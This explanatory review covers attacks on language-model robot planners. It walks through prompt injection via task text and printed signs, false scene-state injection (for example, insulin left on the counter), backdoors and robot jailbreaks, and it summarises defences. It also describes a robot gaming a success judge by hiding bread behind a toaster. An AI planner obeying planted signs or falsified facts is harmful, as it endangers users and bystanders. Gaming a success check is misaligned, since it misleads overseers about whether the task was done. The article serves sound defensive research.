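# Goal hijacking and reward hacking in language-model planners for robots

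## How a language model plans for a robot, and how its goal can be changed

A language-model planner is a large language model that turns a person's instruction and a written description of the scene into a sequence of steps for a robot. A separate executor carries out the steps. It consists of ready-made skills (such as "pick up the sponge"), motion planners that work out a path for the arm, and controllers that drive the motors. Roboticists took up this division of labour in earnest in 2022. Planning a household chore takes a lot of everyday knowledge, for instance that an oven needs preheating before the food goes in. A model trained on huge amounts of text already has much of that knowledge, so nobody has to program it rule by rule.

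Such a robot can end up working towards a goal its user did not set, through either goal hijacking or reward hacking. In goal hijacking, an attacker makes the planner pursue a different goal. Reward hacking needs no attacker. It happens when the designers give the system a score to maximize and the system earns that score without doing the task.

### One instruction, once round the loop

Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bread in the fridge. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next in a notation general enough for many current designs. At time t, the planner receives the instruction, U, and a state, S_t = (O_t, R_t, Q_t, F_t). O lists the objects and their attributes, such as bread, a tomato and a closed fridge. R holds the relations between them, such as the bread being on the counter. Q covers what the robot can do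 with each object and what stage the task has reached, and F is feedback from the steps already tried. The planner, π, maps the instruction and state to a plan, A_t = π(U, S_t). The executor translates the plan into movements, which change the kitchen. Perception and bookkeeping software then writes a new state, S_{t+1}, from which the planner can plan again.

The planner usually receives the state as text and treats it as fact. A planner without its own camera has no other way to observe the kitchen. If the text places the bread on the counter, the plan starts at the counter, whether or not the bread is there. In the prompt used in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), the user's request supplies only the goal. The other fields contain the current observation, the valid actions, a summary of the last step and a simulation of what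 each valid action would lead to, with optional fields for error messages and past experience.

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) tested the closest published equivalent of the bread task, "put salmon in the fridge", in VirtualHome, a household simulator, and its system completed the task in every run. The system's plans are short Python-like programs. With bread in place of salmon, the program would find the bread, grab it, find the fridge, open it and put the bread in. Before a step, the program checks the step's precondition and runs a repair if the check fails. For example, it finds the bread if the robot is not close to it, and opens the fridge if it is closed. In the simulator, a language model also does the checking, using the relevant part of the simulator's state to judge whether the condition holds. In a fuller kind of feedback, the planner itself receives a description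 of what happened, such as that the grasp slipped and the bread is on the floor, and writes a new plan from there.

Three designs from 2022 set the pattern for using language models to plan for robots. ProgPrompt gives the model a program-like list of the robot's actions and the objects in the room, with a few worked examples, and has the model write the next program. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, in which the language model scores a fixed list of skills by how useful each would be next, and a second score estimates whether the robot could carry out the skill from where it stands. In *Code as Policies* (2022), the model writes the robot's control code directly, including the parts that process object detectors' output and call the control functions. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits that work with crystallizing the use of model-written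 programs as robot policies.

These early loops were incomplete. SayCan, as first published, had no dependable way to detect that a skill had failed, and Singh and colleagues ran their real robot arm without the precondition checks because they could not track the state reliably.

The planner turns an instruction into subgoals, which are intermediate results on the way to completing the task. Each subgoal specifies a state of the world but not the movements that bring it about. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cleaning a fridge, where the subgoals are, in order, that the cloth is soaked, the robot is holding it, the robot is next to the fridge, and the fridge is clean. For the bread, the subgoals would be "the bread is in the gripper", "the fridge is open" and "the bread is in the fridge". One recent planner, *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), prompts its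 model for exactly four subgoals per household task, each describing "WHAT to achieve, not HOW".

Users almost never state subgoals. They mention "bread" and "fridge" and leave the intermediate steps to the model, so the instruction provides little basis for checking those steps. Models also get subgoals wrong on their own. Li and colleagues found that some models, given the task "drinking water", listed an open freezer as part of the final goal, when it was at most an intermediate step.

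### Where the goal can change

An attacker or a badly chosen score can change the goal at five places in this loop: the task text, the camera input, the state text, the model's weights, and the reward or success check.

An attacker can change the robot's goal through the task text. For example, if the robot takes its chores from a shared household app, someone else with access could add a line to the entry about the bread. The planner receives one block of text and may well plan for all of it, including a subgoal such as "the bread is in the bin". This is prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that the planner treats as an instruction. It is direct prompt injection because the text enters through the task.

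Indirect prompt injection enters through something the robot observes or retrieves. A camera is enough if some model in the system can read. For example, someone sticks a printed note to the fridge door, the words reach the planner along with the rest of the scene, and the plan acquires the subgoal "the bread is on the doorstep". The attack works because language models cannot reliably tell data from instructions, a weakness that attackers first exploited by planting text in web pages and documents. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to language-model agents, lists contaminated memory databases, forged chat logs and tools as other routes. It classifies all of these as goal hijacking because each becomes an input to the model, whatever its source.

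An attacker who can alter the state text can change the plan more subtly, by adding a false fact instead of an instruction. Suppose the state text wrongly records that the fridge is full and that the top shelf must be cleared before anything else goes in. The household keeps its insulin on that shelf. The planner sets the subgoal "the insulin is on the counter", then "the bread is in the fridge", and the robot leaves the insulin out to get warm.

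This is subgoal substitution, in which a false intermediate fact makes a harmful plan look like the user's own task. Every step makes sense given the state the planner received, and the final step is the one the user asked for. A person who compared the plan with the instruction would probably think clearing the shelf was reasonable. A filter that scanned the state text for commands would find none, which is why Liu and colleagues distinguish this attack from indirect prompt injection. They list several variants: swapping the object, changing the destination, inserting an extra action, and steering what the robot does after a failure. In one of their simulated scenes, the user asked for bread and the robot successfully picked up a tomato.

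Someone who can tamper with the model's training can change the goal in the weights. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a trigger is present, perhaps an ordinary word in the instruction or a particular object in the room. The robot puts the bread in the fridge in every test without the trigger, but when the trigger is present, its plan contains the subgoal "the fridge is unplugged". Gan and colleagues class backdoors as a combined threat because the attack needs both an altered model and the right input. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, emphasizes that the payload sits in the weights or the training data. Someone who checked the day's inputs would find at most a harmless-looking word.

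The last place where the goal can change is the reward or success check, and this requires no attacker. Every project needs some way to decide whether the robot did the job. To train SayCan's skills, Ahn and colleagues showed videos of the robot to three human raters and gave a reward of 1 if two of them agreed that it had succeeded, and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues compared the simulator's final state with a list of conditions. A cheaper method is to use a success judge, a model that looks at the robot's attempt and decides whether the task was done. Suppose the judge receives only a single photograph of the kitchen at the end of each attempt. A plan with the subgoal "the bread is out of sight and the fridge is closed" would then get the same verdict as one that puts the bread in the fridge, and the robot could meet that subgoal with less work by pushing the loaf behind the toaster.

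Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the objective is a reward signal or a score. People often call the score a proxy reward, meaning what the system actually optimizes rather than the outcome the designer wants. A poor success check does little harm if it is only used to report results. It starts to shape behaviour once somebody trains the planner on its output or lets the robot retry until an attempt passes, because both procedures favour any faulty behaviour that the check misses.

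*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and tabulates attacks by the part of the robot they target. It lists jailbreaks under planning, backdoors under perception, planning and action, and memory poisoning under the agent's long-term components. The table has no row for the reward or the success check. That is reasonable for a table of attacks, but a flawed reward or success check can also lead a robot to do something other than what the household wanted, such as leaving bread behind the toaster.

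### Hijacking and jailbreaking

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to comply with a harmful request that its training would normally make it refuse. In a hijacking, the user wants the bread in the fridge, and nothing in that request calls for a refusal. Little in the plan does either, because safety training does not teach a model to refuse steps like "take the small box off the top shelf and put it on the counter." Better refusals would make a robot harder to jailbreak, but they would not stop a hijacked robot from putting the insulin on the counter.

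Chu makes a related point about defences in general. His survey places jailbreaking at the level of the foundation model and prompt injection at the level where an agent uses its tools. He argues, with a proof, that a control at one level has no power to detect an attack confined to another. This strong claim covers only attacks that stay within one level, and he warns that attacks on agents can cross between levels. The bread example needs only the weaker claim that a control at one level can miss an attack at another. A filter for harmful requests would not help there, because the request it checks is harmless.

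The literature does not always distinguish goal hijacking from jailbreaking. Gan and colleagues define goal hijacking as any manipulation that makes a model deviate from its intended purpose. A jailbroken robot would seem to fit that definition, since its manufacturer did not intend it to hurt people. The narrower definition, a goal that the *user* did not set, avoids this overlap and makes clear that the user is the one who is unpleasantly surprised.

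Research on attacking these robots began with jailbreaks. *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used spoken requests to draw harmful actions from several planning systems, including Code as Policies and ProgPrompt, and from a physical robot arm. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) used a method named RoboPAIR to draw harmful actions from NVIDIA's Dolphins self-driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a Unitree Go2 robot dog, often with a success rate of 100%. Later work studied attacks on robots whose users ask for nothing harmful.

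### A wrong plan is not yet a wrong act

Unlike a chatbot's text, a robot's plan has to be carried out before it can do harm, and each step must be physically possible. Suppose an attacker gets the subgoal "the bread is in the oven" into the plan. If the oven door is shut and the plan has no step for opening it, the robot can't put the bread in. Studies of these attacks therefore need to measure both planning-level success, which means that the attacker's goal appears in the plan, and execution-level success, which means that the goal has been achieved in the world or the simulator after the plan has run.

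Even without an attacker, a robot can fail to carry out a correct plan. Ahn and colleagues gave SayCan 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, the planner was right on all 21 requests, but the robot completed only a third of them because the chained movements kept failing.

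SayCan builds physical possibility into the choice of a step more directly than the other designs. For each skill, it multiplies the language model's estimate of the probability that the skill is a useful next step for the instruction by a learned estimate of the probability that the skill will succeed from the current state. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, adds it to the record and repeats the calculation until the best next entry is "done". In an example with invented numbers, the robot is across the room from the bread. "Pick up the bread" gets 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.05 for feasibility, a product of 0.03. "Go to the counter" gets 0.3 and 0.9, a product of 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first. When Ahn and colleagues removed the feasibility score, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%.

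A planner that writes out a whole plan at once has to get the preconditions right by itself. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li and colleagues tested 18 language models and reported rates of 45.2% for feasibility errors and 19.5% for missing steps alone. A typical mistake was fetching something from a closed container, such as a fridge, without opening it first. The models are from 2024, so the rates are surely out of date, but this is still the kind of mistake to look for.

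A robot may be able to execute every step of a plan and still not finish the task, whether the goal came from the user or an attacker. In the best ProgPrompt configuration that Singh and colleagues tested, 90% of the actions were executable, but only 40% of the runs met every goal condition. For "make toast", every action was executable and no run succeeded. Part of the shortfall comes from strict scoring, which compared each result with one correct final state even when a task had several reasonable endings.

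Liu and colleagues measured both planning and action, and found that some attacks that succeed at the planning stage fail when the robot acts. But the mechanisms that cause these failures do not distinguish the user's goal from anyone else's. A precondition check that opens a closed fridge for the bread will also open a closed oven for it if the attacker's goal requires that.

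## Printed signs that redirect drones and vehicles

Attacking a robot through its camera takes very little access, just a printed sign placed where the robot will see it. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on two drone tasks, a driving task and a small robot car. They assume the attacker cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software, but knows the vehicle's task and the standing prompt its makers gave the model, and can try out signs on the same model beforehand.

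### How a sign becomes an instruction

The planners in these tests are vision-language models, which are language models that accept pictures as well as text. Burbano and colleagues write the model's answer as y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)), where I is the camera picture and p is the written prompt. The encoder f_v and the tokenizer f_t convert the picture and the prompt into the same kind of numerical representation, and the language model f_l processes both together. The formula has no term that marks whether a word came from the operator or from a poster on a wall.

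Image classifiers have a related weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, recounts how a handwritten label stuck to an object led CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to classify the object by the label rather than its appearance. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text cut accuracy by 26% on average. A planner that makes the same mistake can choose the wrong action, such as turning left instead of braking.

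Simply holding up a sign often fails. In one driving example, GPT-4o braked for pedestrians on a crossing despite a sign with an instruction to go ahead. When Burbano and colleagues changed the sign's colours but kept the words, the model chose to drive on. They therefore tuned both wording and appearance, using a second language model to suggest phrases and an automated search to choose among phrases and colours. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the wording mattered more, but the appearance could still determine whether a sign worked. The researchers do not yet know why.

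The team also wanted one sign that would work from many viewpoints, since an attacker can't know exactly where a drone will be when it takes its picture. When they tuned a separate sign for each landing picture, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the general-purpose sign. But on new pictures, the rate was only 48% for the single-view signs, compared with 71% for the general-purpose one.

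### Landing, tracking and driving

In the landing task, the model must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for a drone's emergency landing. The attack succeeds if the model picks the crowded roof. In the tracking task, a drone system called CloudTrack searches for a particular police car, and the attack succeeds if the model identifies the attacker's civilian car as the police car. The pictures for both tasks came from simulators.

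The driving task uses real street photographs and DriveLM, a system that gives the model six camera views and a series of questions about the objects in the scene, their movements and the safe actions. The attack succeeds if the model selects the attacker's chosen action, such as driving on when it should brake for pedestrians.

Burbano and colleagues ran each task on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a small open-weight model. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each model gave the attacker's answer.

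| Task | Model | No sign, new pictures | CHAI sign, pictures used for tuning | CHAI sign, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 | 21.9 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking | InternVL2.5 | 15.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 33.1 | 54.7 | 51.3 |

On new driving pictures, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without any sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o. It is hard to tell how precise these figures are because Burbano and colleagues collected "over one hundred images" in total and don't report the number of trials for each task.

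The comparison attack was SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a vision-language model chooses misleading text and where to place it, separately for each picture. With GPT-4o, SceneTAP reached 6% on landing, 77% on tracking and 56% on driving. With InternVL2.5, it reached 27% on landing and 43% on tracking. CHAI did better on every task with both models, although its lead on tracking with GPT-4o was modest. SceneTAP could not be tested on new pictures because it needs each picture as input before it can generate the text.

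Readable words also worked better than the older adversarial patch, a printed pattern that means nothing to people but confuses a vision model. In the landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture misled a third model, LLaVA, 10% of the time. A patch covering 64% raised that to 40% but would be impossible to hide.

Burbano and colleagues class all of these signs as indirect prompt injection, but only the driving signs clearly give the planner an instruction. The landing sign falsely marks a roof as safe, and the tracking sign labels a civilian car as a police car. These two work more like the false record of a full fridge in the bread example. Neither contains a command, so a filter for commands would miss them too.

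### From a wrong answer to a wrong movement

All the rates in the table measure planning-level success, since the model only answered questions about still pictures. Burbano and colleagues also connected the landing planner to a simulated drone in AirSim, a flight simulator, where it could choose between a clear roof and one with debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the roof with debris, it went there in 92% of the runs, even though the height, angle and light kept changing during the flight. This result measures execution-level success in a simulator. The paper does not give the number of runs.

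For the physical test, the team put printed signs in front of a small robot car in the corridors of a university building. GPT-4o gave the attacker's command 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a sign on another robot vehicle, and 93% with a sign elsewhere in the scene. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%, respectively. These rates count the models' driving commands, not collisions. The team did not report a SceneTAP result for the car.

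GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it had detected the danger. In one case, it described the obstacles and mentioned that the car could hit something by moving forward, but recommended doing so because the sign suggested it was safe. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, but better obstacle detection alone would probably not have prevented this mistake.

The robot-car tests covered good and poor lighting, but the published rates do not separate the two. To test rain, the team applied a rain-simulating filter to the new landing and tracking pictures. With the filter, GPT-4o's error rate stayed at about 72% on landing and fell from 91% to 80% on tracking, while InternVL2.5's rose by about ten points on both tasks. Rain shouldn't make a sign more persuasive, so a change of ten points may be little more than noise.

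Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also got GPT-4o to choose a left turn. An attacker could make a sign less obvious by using a language that bystanders don't know. In another demonstration, an attack sign near a real stop sign changed the model's answer from stopping to turning left. These are individual examples, without success rates.

### What the sign has to compete with

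Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, argue that CHAI mostly tests whether a model can be fooled into a wrong answer about a scene. In the driving task, the model has to say which action the vehicle should take. No passenger has told it to go straight on, for example, so the sign has no explicit instruction to override.

Chang and colleagues added such instructions and tested seven models on image editing and on handling household objects. Most models could read plain text overlaid on a picture but often left it out of their plans. GPT-5 tended to follow the user's instruction and ignore the text, whether it was helpful or misleading. This is some reason to doubt that CHAI's rates would carry over to a car with a fixed destination.

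A carefully tuned attack can still succeed when the user has explicitly asked for something unrelated. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested this on digital agents. Ordinary instructions injected into an image succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial models, but the team's tuned text triggered a harmful software action at least 47% of the time on each of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests involved no vehicles, but they show that newer models still have this weakness. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices. Navigation and safety questions were among the easiest to attack, and stronger reasoning did not necessarily help.

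### Some signs must be obeyed

A car's planner cannot defend against malicious signs by ignoring all text in the scene, because the car would then drive past "Road Closed" signs. A household robot might manage without reading text, although even there a notice about wet paint can be useful.

Chang and colleagues call this problem trust boundary confusion. Their example is a sign that reads "turn right". The sign directs the car around an obstacle when it stands next to a roadblock, but is irrelevant to the journey when it advertises a car park. An attacker could also put the same words where a right turn leads off a cliff. Chang and colleagues call it a fail-closed error when the vehicle follows its user's instruction despite a legitimate warning, and a fail-open error when it follows a sign it should have ignored. Any rule based only on the wording will lead to one of these errors, because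 the words are the same in every case.

Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences but test none of them:

- **Filtering.** The system could remove text from the camera picture, or check the planner's output for signs of injected commands. Removing text would also remove useful signs. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of self-driving cars struggling with flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks.
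- **Training.** Developers could train the model to disregard text in its surroundings, which would sacrifice the same useful information. Training the model to resist hostile signs specifically would avoid that, but the team left it for future work.
- **Authentication.** The vehicle could accept instructions only from sources it can verify. This suits a smart speaker with a few known users. It breaks down on a public street or in a disaster zone, where the vehicle may need to listen to a stranger.
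- **Provable protection.** Researchers have built vision systems with a mathematical guarantee that a patch of limited size cannot change the answer, and Burbano and colleagues think the idea could extend to signs. They don't discuss the price, but such a guarantee would seem to apply to a real stop sign of the same size too.

They conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate, given its physical state, its surroundings and its mission. In the landing case, this could work because people visible on the roof are evidence against a sign declaring it safe. The judgment is much harder when a sign directs a car down a clear but wrong street, because nothing in view contradicts the sign. Designers could also decide in advance which parts of a mission each source may change, so that the planner has less to judge.

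Chang and colleagues built a system that makes a version of this judgement in three calls to the model. The model first lists all the text and symbols in the scene, then decides whether they are a legitimate warning or an attempt to divert the task, and then writes the plan. On an image-editing agent running GPT-4o, a simple filter blocked all the misleading text but also all the helpful text, such as copyright warnings. With the three calls, misleading text succeeded at most 5.3% of the time across seven styles of attack, while the agent followed helpful text at least 80.7% of the time.

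The evidence for vehicles consists of single cases. In an edited street scene, the unprotected planner drove past a "Road Closed" sign, while the protected one stopped. When both were instructed to drive ahead, the unprotected planner followed a billboard's right-turn message instead, while the protected one kept going. Chang and colleagues also recreated the CHAI landing attack, and their system picked the safe roof after comparing the sign with the people standing there.

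Three calls in a row take longer than one, and that delay is a serious problem in a moving car. If the system decides that a sign is legitimate, the planner also sets aside the user's instruction and follows the sign alone, so an attacker who fooled that check would have more control than the user. The system copies the sign's words into text before judging them, and Chang and colleagues found that some of those words could then work as an ordinary text injection.

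### Redirecting navigation through text

An attacker can also disrupt a navigation planner through its text input instead of its camera. *PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds hostile text to the written input of two navigation agents. The method tries a piece of text on a simulated copy of the agent, measures the damage to the route and revises the text. The attacker wants the agent to miss its target or take a worse route, not to reach a particular destination, so the success rate counts failed missions.

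The indoor agent, NavGPT, follows written directions through buildings. The attack succeeded 75% of the time whether NavGPT ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, compared with 50% for the best of four simpler injection attacks. On the outdoor agent, which plans drone flights, it succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 85% for the best simpler attack. The paper's headline figure of 87.5% is the average of the indoor and outdoor success rates.

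NavGPT navigated poorly even without an attack. With GPT-3.5, it scored 14.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines reaching the target with taking a short route. The attack lowered this score to 3.6, but the average navigation error rose only from 8.49 to 8.76. The outdoor agent flew its routes perfectly without an attack, and Liu, He and colleagues counted any deviation as a complete failure. Its 100% result is therefore less striking than it seems, although the deviations were large.

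"Outdoor" describes the task, not where the experiment took place. The 2026 survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists PINA as tested in simulation, and CHAI as tested in both simulation and physical scenes. PINA reports no flights by a real drone.

They tried one defence on NavGPT, which was to put a reminder of the original goal before each instruction. The reminder is very easy to add, and it reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 68.8%. They do not give the number of test runs, but NavGPT's rates in the main comparison are all multiples of 1/16, up to rounding. If each rate came from 16 runs, the attack succeeded in 11 runs with the reminder, one fewer than without it.

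## False scene descriptions that change a robot's plan

Reminding a planner of its goal does little to stop an attacker who leaves the goal alone and changes the facts the planner is given. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published such an attack, called environment state-text injection (ESTI). As in the example of the insulin on the fridge shelf, the user's instruction stays the same, but false facts in the state text change the robot's plan.

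The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* distinguishes instruction integrity (nobody has tampered with the robot's orders) from fact integrity (nobody has tampered with its description of the world). ESTI breaks only fact integrity. CHAI's landing sign did something similar with its false claim about a roof, but anyone nearby could read the sign, while people in the kitchen can't see a false record in the robot's software.

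### A tomato in place of the bread

When the user asked for bread and got a tomato, a false entry in any of the state's four parts could have caused the swap. The entries below are invented, but each works in a way that Liu and colleagues describe.

The most direct way to misdirect the robot is through a false entry in O, the list of objects. Suppose a loaf and a tomato lie on the counter, the robot is told to pick up the bread, and the list attaches the name "bread" to the tomato's identifier. The planner writes an ordinary plan to go to the counter, reach for the object with that identifier, close the gripper and lift. The executor follows the identifier, so the robot lifts the tomato. A false position in R, the relations, can cause a similar swap. If R places the bread to the left of the sink, where the tomato actually is, a robot that grasps by location will pick up the tomato. In both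 cases, the plan may still read "pick up the bread", so comparing its wording with the instruction would not reveal the error.

If Q, the possible actions and task stage, lists the loaf as something the gripper can't hold and the tomato as the item due now, the planner may choose the tomato. If F, the feedback, falsely states that the loaf has fallen out of reach and lists the tomato as its replacement, the swap looks like a sensible way to recover from a mistake.

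Even without an attacker, planners often fail to stop when the scene description doesn't match the task. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models household tasks with scene descriptions that lacked every object the task needed. The right response was to produce no plan. In one simulator, however, 37.6% of the objects that Llama 3.3 70B mentioned in its goals did not exist in the scene, up from 1.5% with matching descriptions. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash rose only from 0% to 6%. Some models substituted objects that were in the scene, for example by turning on the shower when asked to turn on a missing washing machine.

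These models are now old, and the exact rates matter less than the two ways they fail. A model can ignore the scene description and plan as if the missing object were there, or it can accept the description and use a different object. An attacker who falsifies the scene description relies on the planner accepting it.

### What the attacker can change

Liu and colleagues assume the attacker acts at the last point before the state reaches the planner. The attacker chooses one goal before the run and can't change it. They write the goal as p_a = ⟨a, o, d, r⟩, where a is an action, o the object, d an optional destination and r the condition that should hold at the end. For the tomato, these would be "pick up", "tomato", no destination and "in the gripper".

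The attacker may alter only records that bear on this goal. In symbols, I ⊆ W(S_t) ∩ Rel(G_a, S_t), where I is the set of altered records, W(S_t) is everything the current state can express, and Rel(G_a, S_t) is the set of records about the objects, relations, actions and task stages that the attacker's goal, G_a, involves. For example, an attacker targeting the tomato can't rewrite the entry for the washing machine.

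The altered scene description must keep its usual format, refer only to objects that exist, and involve only actions that the robot can perform. Its records must agree with one another, but they need not match the room. For example, they can list the loaf as in the cupboard when it is on the counter. The attacker has no access to the instruction, the hidden system prompt, the model's weights, the executor or the kitchen.

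Most of these restrictions limit the attacker, but the requirements about form and agreement also make the attack work. Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time. The figures for the full attack match those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, so the test apparently used that setup. When they stopped matching each false fact to the kind of record that would normally hold it, planning-level success fell from 100% to 12.5%. When they instead let the altered records contradict one another, it fell to 37.5%. A plain command in the same simulator changed 88.46% of the plans, far more than the misplaced facts did.

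The 37.5% result is mildly good news for defenders. An attacker who can reach only some of the relevant records may leave contradictions, which weakened the attack considerably.

### How many plans changed, and how many outcomes

Liu and colleagues built a test set, ESTI-Bench, that scores the plan and the outcome separately. They ran each task with the true state, with harmless extra text of about the same length and style as the attack, and with the attack itself. They scored the attack only on runs where the robot had completed the user's task without it, so that they didn't blame the attack for failures that would have happened anyway.

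In the paper, planning-level success means g_P(A) = 1, where A is the plan, and execution-level success means g_E(x_T) = 1, where x_T is the final state of the world. Each success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of counted runs. If the robot simply drops the bread, the attack does not count as a success on either measure.

The percentages are consistent with 150 runs per environment. If so, the robot completed the user's task in 104 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in AI2-THOR. Under attack, all 104 plans adopted the attacker's goal (100%), and 50 achieved it (48.08%).

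The other two environments were ProgPrompt in its household simulator and VoxPoser, in which a language model helps build three-dimensional maps that guide a robot arm. For comparison, the team wrote the same goals as commands and inserted them at the same place in the state text. The table gives percentages, which for the attacks cover only the counted runs.

| Model | Environment | User's tasks completed, no attack | Plans changed by commands | Plans changed by false facts | Attacker's outcome reached with false facts |
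|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 45.33 | 66.18 | 100.00 | 47.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 25.33 | 86.84 | 97.37 | 42.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 69.33 | 88.46 | 100.00 | 48.08 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 36.67 | 50.91 | 98.18 | 63.64 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 38.67 | 81.03 | 91.38 | 41.38 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 70.00 | 6.67 | 47.62 | 34.29 |
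| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 30.00 | 28.89 | 91.11 | 44.44 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 41.33 | 67.74 | 100.00 | 48.39 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 68.67 | 5.83 | 100.00 | 50.49 |

Averaged over the three environments, false facts changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plan in 99.12% of the counted runs and produced the attacker's outcome in 45.75%. Commands changed the plan in 80.49% and produced the attacker's outcome in 34.62%. An adversarial suffix and three kinds of jailbreak prompt from BadRobot did worse on average than the commands.

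Liu and colleagues argue that false facts lead to more workable plans because they fit the scene, but their averages support this only slightly. About 46% of the plans that false facts changed reached the attacker's outcome, compared with 43% of those that commands changed. False facts therefore succeed more often than commands at execution mostly because they change more plans.

In some tests, false facts disturbed the robot's behaviour less than commands did. On ProgPrompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the team's measure of how far the actions departed from the normal sequence was 3.01 for false facts and 4.59 for commands. Someone watching for odd behaviour would have had less to notice, even though false facts achieved the attacker's goal more often.

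### Resisting commands is not enough

The contrast between commands and false facts was clearest in Qwen-3.6-Plus. In AI2-THOR, the model adopted the attacker's goal in 5.83% of runs when the goal came as a command, and in every run when it came as false facts about the scene.

GPT-5.6-luna is the exception in AI2-THOR, where false facts changed only 47.62% of its plans and produced the attacker's outcome in 34.29% of the runs. The five comparison attacks scored between 5.71% and 6.67% on both measures. But the model adopted the attacker's goal more than 90% of the time in the other two environments, so it is not generally immune to false facts. Liu and colleagues don't explain what was different about AI2-THOR.

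When GPT-5.6-luna did adopt the attacker's goal there, 72% of the plans worked, the highest share in the study. Perhaps the false facts misled it mainly in tasks with simple actions, but the paper has no breakdown by task to check this.

Oddly, the comparison attacks all scored nearly the same, each reaching the attacker's outcome in six or seven of 105 runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same simulator, the weakest comparison attack and the misplaced facts also reached it in seven runs each. The attacker's goal may come true in about seven runs even without an attack. Liu and colleagues don't report how often that happens, though the CHAI tests do include this figure. If this guess is right, the AI2-THOR rates are up to seven points too high, which would not change the overall findings much.

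Some evidence from outside robotics also suggests that false information misleads language models more often than injected commands do. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacked language models that were filling in industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and customs records. GPT-4o accepted falsified information in 100% of the trials and obeyed commands to override its instructions in 30%. For a Claude Sonnet model, whose version number differs between parts of the paper, the rates were 45% and 0%.

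Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification looks like an ordinary correction, while an override is an open request for the model to break its instructions. Their test separated false facts from commands less cleanly than ESTI did, because the attack text was still a command to change a value.

### Why half of the changed plans failed

Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues kept a task only if the objects for the attacker's goal existed, the robot supported the necessary actions and the simulator could check the result. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than half of the changed plans still failed at execution. The team attributes these failures to missing or infeasible steps, unavailable or unreachable objects, limits on the robot's movements, and unmet preconditions, such as a container that was still shut. They don't say how often each problem occurred.

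*RPMS* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a text-based household, describes agents that try to use an object from the wrong place or without opening its container. The simulator returns only "Nothing happens", so the agent can't tell which condition it missed. Its beliefs about the room then become less accurate, and more of its actions fail. A false fact could start the same cycle and make the attacker's plan fail along with the user's.

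Users run into the same obstacles as attackers. On ProgPrompt, the robot with DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 45% of users' tasks without an attack, and the attacker got their outcome in 47% of the counted runs. The figures were 25% and 42% on VoxPoser, and 69% and 48% in AI2-THOR. The comparison is rough because the attacker's rates cover only tasks that the robot had already completed once. Still, much of the gap between plan and outcome seems to come from ordinary execution errors. Engineers are working to eliminate these errors, and a more capable executor would probably carry out more of the attacker's plans too.

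### What the rates leave out

The experiment starts after the attacker has gained control of the relevant state records, so a rate of 99% does not mean that an attacker could hijack 99% of robots. Liu and colleagues mention several ways an attacker might gain this control, including fooled perception, a corrupted map, a faulty store of past states and false feedback, but they don't carry out any of them. They acknowledge that their rates measure the effects of a corrupted state, not how likely the corruption is.

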